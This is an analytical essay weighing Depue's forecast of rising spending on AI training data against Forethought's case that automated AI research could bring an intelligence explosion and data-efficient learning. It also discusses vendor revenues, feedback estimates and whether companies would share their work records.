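Depue starts from the scaling results of the early 2020s, in which models improved smoothly as developers increased model size and data together. Compute is still growing quickly, but useful public text is limited to about 300 trillion tokens. He thinks developers are also running short of hard, gradable tasks for RL.

His boldest premise is that present methods, pretraining and RL, will be able to do most economically valuable work with more compute and small improvements in algorithms, with physical work about three years behind. As evidence, he points out that models are usually weakest where the web has little data. He thinks they would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had equally good data for those tasks.

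Depue doesn't expect more efficient learning to remove the need for data. Fundamental advances are slow and hard to predict, and even a perfect learner can't pick up an undocumented procedure that it never sees.

He also expects the most obscure data to be among the most valuable. An employer whose AI system does 99% of a job still needs a person for the rest. Data on the last 1% could save the employer that person's wages, so a developer can justify paying far more for it than for an ordinary 1% improvement.

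The premise that AI lags in law and accounting only because it lacks data is doubtful, since models scored zero on GDPx's legal tasks even though a large amount of legal text is public. Depue could reply that the missing data is RL tasks rather than text, but paying lawyers may not be enough to get them to agree on how to grade those tasks.

### How much do developers spend on data?

Depue estimates that AI developers pay outside vendors roughly $7 billion a year for data, not counting work they do themselves, and predicts more than $100 billion a year by 2030. Independent totals are hard to find. Epoch AI breaks down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers into compute, staff and other costs, and doesn't list data separately.

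The vendors' own revenue is a rough check. The Mercor figures are from 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, and the Handshake figure is from Hornstein and Weinberg, *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. The other two are from *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry.

| Vendor | Revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion a year | Rate in June 2026 |
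| Handshake (AI training only) | Nearly $1 billion a year | Latest reported rate |
| Surge AI | Over $1 billion | 2024 |
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 |

These four figures add up to nearly $5 billion, and two of them are old, so $7 billion for the whole industry is plausible. Some of this revenue comes from customers that don't build models, though only about 9% of Mercor's did in the first half of 2026.

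The prediction for 2030 is less certain. Spending would have to nearly double every year to grow from $7 billion to $100 billion in four years. Depue calls growth of more than tenfold reasonable, but exactly tenfold growth would give only $70 billion. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier. If total spending grew at that rate, it would reach about $58 billion in 2030.

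Palazzolo reports in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that data companies' customers have also cut spending from time to time and that Scale AI missed its revenue and profit targets. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese developers pay around 10,000 yuan ($1,400) for a full record of someone doing a piece of work. The developers now train models with and without a purchased data set to see whether it helped, and stop buying from suppliers whose data are messy.

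PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes an OpenAI forecast of $500 million in spending on training data in one year and less in later years. If a handful of large developers account for most of Depue's $7 billion, they spend an average of about $1 billion each, so OpenAI's forecast is either out of date or leaves out some of what vendors sell.

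Investors seem to side with Depue for now. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). But Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, compared with 91% in early 2026. It plans to sell more training and testing to ordinary companies, so its success wouldn't show that AI developers were spending what Depue predicts.

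Spending on data is still tiny compared with spending on computing, so developers could afford to spend far more on data if it kept improving their models. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to investingLive (2026), about 100 times Depue's figure for data. Much of that pays for serving customers rather than training models. The blog post *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* considers only the training that follows pretraining, and estimates that human data cost more than compute at that stage.

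### Automating AI research first

Forethought expects developers to keep scaling up until AI systems match people at AI research. It thinks a software intelligence explosion could follow, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster while the number of chips stays roughly constant. Developers would then have the improved systems learn thousands of ordinary jobs from real records of the work.

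In this account, the explosion begins roughly when a company's AI systems alone could make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. Forethought guesses that people and AI together would then supply ten times as much thinking as people alone. If thinking and compute contribute equally to research progress, software would improve about three times as fast (the square root of 10).

Forethought argues that a shortage of text wouldn't stop an explosion in AI progress, because better software gets the same ability from less compute and less data. Researchers can also use the same data in every experiment. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that some inventions, such as the Transformer, help much more at large scale. Forethought concedes that this could very plausibly prevent an explosion, but calls it a limit on compute. That seems fair, since a company with a fixed number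 of chips couldn't train on much more data even if it had more.

### Can AI take over research before it learns efficiently?

Forethought is much less confident about reaching that starting point. It acknowledges that a lack of data, especially on research judgement, could significantly delay the automation of AI research. If skills learned through RL still transfer poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. Depue's programme would then have to succeed in at least one profession, AI research, before Forethought's could begin.

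Some evidence suggests that models are acquiring research judgement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by people and by Claude. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. Researchers are also using AI more. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

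AI systems have been less successful when working independently. The Decoder describes a METR test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour. METR then let six AI models try to improve on an already fast version, with up to $10,000 each to spend. AI agents have made only small contributions so far. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples and may quickly clear the low branches but still leave the high ones to people.

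A more basic objection, from a reader of Forethought's essay, is that research methods keep changing, so researchers have to develop good judgement about each new technique from very little experience. If AI systems can't do that until they learn about as efficiently as people, the intelligence explosion can't produce efficient learning, because it needs efficient learning to start.

Forethought answers that AI systems don't have to be good at every part of research. They could make up for poor judgement with speed, greater numbers, constant testing and long periods of thought, while people handled the parts with the least data. That might be enough to speed up research for a while. But people would still have to choose what to try, which is what the agents in METR's and Kirgis's studies did worst.

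### Leaving human writing behind

Even if AI systems take over research, Forethought expects them to lack training data about their own inventions. Today's models learned about the Transformer mainly from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs written by people who used it, rather than from the paper that introduced it. When an AI system invents a replacement, no comparable material will exist. The system could match human researchers on techniques it learned from people but fall behind them on techniques it invented.

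Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". Adding one AI-written paper to the next training set wouldn't be enough, because models learn little from a single document. Developers would need AI systems to write many varied documents showing the technique in use, or find ways for models to learn from fewer documents. Either would slow progress, as would avoiding promising inventions because they were too unfamiliar.

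Improving data quality would also become harder once AI systems outperform the best people, because there would be no better human examples to buy. Until now, developers have mostly raised quality by removing bad text or buying work from better experts. OpenAI, for instance, reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Systems that outperform the best experts would have to create their own examples, perhaps by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and training on the result. Forethought thinks this is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

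Self-play already produces better-than-human examples of Go, where the rules determine who wins. Better-than-human examples of management or medicine would be much harder to verify, because a worse decision can look just as convincing to the people judging it.

### Would progress still speed up?

Forethought claims that these data problems would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. In its example, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, then one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make both steps take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes six weeks, which is still much faster.

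This works only if the delay is about the same proportion at each step. The last row of the table shows how large the later delay would have to be to cancel the speed-up in this example:

| Effect of data problems | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 1 month |
| Both steps take 1.5 times as long | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| Second step takes 6 times as long | 6 months | 6 months |

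A sixfold delay seems unlikely, so the claim is fairly safe if progress would otherwise speed up that sharply. It is less safe if the steps would have taken 4 months and 3.5 months. With the first step taking 1.5 times as long, the speed-up would disappear if the second took just over 1.7 times as long. The delay could easily grow by that much if each generation's methods have less in common with what people have written about than the last generation's did. It could also shrink, because once a developer has found a good way to teach models new techniques, later generations can use it too.

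Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. There is little evidence for or against that figure. Expert-written data has already approached the best human quality in some fields without an obvious slowdown, which suggests the quality problem may be modest. Nobody has observed how well a model works with a major technique that people have never written about.

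### Is the feedback strong enough?

Whether progress would speed up even without data problems is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI systems would accelerate their own improvement with no growth in human researchers or chips. In simplified form, their condition is:

return to research × research boost × capability gain > 1

The return to research is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is set at 1. The capability gain is how much AI improves when algorithms become more efficient. It is about 6.5 on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The research boost is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. For the product of these three numbers to exceed 1, the boost must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

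Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has been about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive in early 2026. In February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, the benefit was not clearly above zero. The ECI score of the best Claude model they consider rose by 16 points between then and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives:

ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.09

Even 9% is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point. But the boost appears to be rising as models improve, so the past average may understate the gain from the next point.

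The calculation may also overstate the contribution of algorithms. If better data accounted for half the growth in efficiency, and AI systems couldn't supply such data, the return to research would fall to 0.5 and the required boost would rise to about 31%. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text was probably a one-time gain, but that developers may be able to automate the production of RL tasks. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them called their estimates "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

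The analysis also allows for progress to speed up in only some fields. AI research needs skills such as programming and optimisation, where programs can check the results. Those skills could improve very quickly while others hardly changed for lack of data. A system with those skills might make AI training far more efficient and still be no better at running a warehouse. It could eventually help with the warehouse too, but only if it discovered ways of learning that worked outside AI research.

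Depue's forecast fits another feedback loop in the paper, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more data and chips to make AI better still. This loop could continue even if AI systems never learned to do research on their own, but it would probably be slower, because customers have to adopt each new system before it can pay for the next data set.

Other forecasters rarely say what they assume about data. In August 2025, METR published a survey on whether effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) at 8%. Better data can raise measured efficiency, so a low estimate might reflect doubts about data, chips or research. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end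 of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Building a successor includes getting its training data, so Clark must expect that AI systems could generate, buy or do without the expert work that developers now pay for.

### Would better learning methods work on ordinary jobs?

Forethought thinks the main benefit of automated research would be a method that learns from as little data as a person does. AI systems might get there by designing better training algorithms, practising on synthetic data, or learning on the job from what is in their context. Forethought expects that models learning on the job would need an internal memory of "thoughts" rather than a list of words. It is unsure whether better training from scratch would be enough, but thinks some combination of these approaches would work.

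AI systems would develop these methods mostly on digital tasks, many of them simulated, so the methods would also have to transfer to messier jobs. Forethought argues they would, because learning methods transfer much better than trained models. Besides AlphaZero, it cites the Transformer, which began as a way to process language and now works for images, sound and robots. People can also learn string theory with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

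These examples show that one method can learn many things, but not that it can learn them all from little data. Robot models also use Transformers, and AgiBot's model still failed at most short tasks after 30,000 hours of labelled data. AlphaZero needed exact rules for every game it learned. Forethought also picked methods that people remember because they spread widely, and many other methods never worked outside the problem they were designed for.

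The example of the brain is weaker than it looks. Evolution didn't prepare people for accounting, but people designed accounting so that people could learn it. Work that people can't learn with a few years of training doesn't become a job. An AI system with very different strengths might not learn the same work easily.

Forethought's best reply is that developers could test whether a learning method transfers. They could develop it on programming and mathematics, then try it on World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and complicated government computer systems. If it worked on all of them, it would probably work on many other jobs. That result would be much stronger evidence than the history of AlphaZero, but it would still provide little evidence about jobs where good and bad results are hard to tell apart.

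### A thousand people for four months

An efficient learner would still need to see the work. Forethought proposes that for each job, 1,000 people record their screens and wear cameras for four months:

1,000 people × 4 months = 4,000 months ≈ 333 years

If a person learns the job in two years, that is about 167 times the experience they need. So the plan would work even if AI systems learned much less efficiently than people. They would still have to learn much more efficiently than today's models, though learning a job after pretraining should take much less data than learning everything from scratch.

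At 40 hours a week, the recordings would total about 680,000 hours per job. If they cost $100 an hour (the earlier guess for recorded expert work), each job would cost $68 million, and 1,000 different jobs would cost $68 billion. So even with much better algorithms, Forethought's plan could require spending similar to Depue's prediction for 2030. It would probably cost less, because most of the people recorded would be doing work their employers already paid for.

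The 333 years of recordings would be less varied than they sound. Something that happens to each worker once in a 40-year career would appear only about eight times. If everyone recorded from May to August, the recordings would miss the preparation of accounts for a year ending in December. No recording would cover the whole of a project that took more than four months. Some skills are also specific to one role in one company, and Forethought accepts that AI would have to learn these more slowly, by shadowing the person who does the job.

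### Would companies share their records?

Forethought sees companies' possible refusal to share data as a bigger uncertainty than the time needed to record it. Many companies now buy AI services only if the developer promises not to train on their data, because they fear helping competitors. Forethought thinks a high enough price could change this. If an AI system trained on a company's records would be worth more than all the company's future profits, the developer could pay the company more than those profits, perhaps in its own shares, and still gain.

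Companies might still hold out for more. Forethought illustrates this with a sandwich industry in which a bread company, a butter company and a cheese company each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9, or $3 each if they share it equally. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, but the third company takes $4 of that because nobody else can supply its product. The two that sold get $1 between them, half of what they earned before. Each company would therefore like to be the only one that refuses, and none wants to sell unless the others do. Forethought isn't sure how often real industries work this way.

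A more promising arrangement is for a developer to train a separate model on one company's records and let only that company use it. A reader of Depue's essay similarly suggested that models should learn inside the data owner's own systems, without the developer gaining anything from what they learn. The company keeps its advantage, so it has much less reason to refuse.

But separate models can't pool what they learn. A company with ten analysts would produce just over three years of experience in four months, compared with 333 years from a thousand people. Three years might be enough for a system that learns as efficiently as a person, but not for one that needs even ten times as much. Private deals would work well only if Forethought is right about learning methods. If Depue is right that advances in those methods are slow and unpredictable, developers will need many companies to share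 records of the same work, and the closest competitors will have the most to lose by agreeing.
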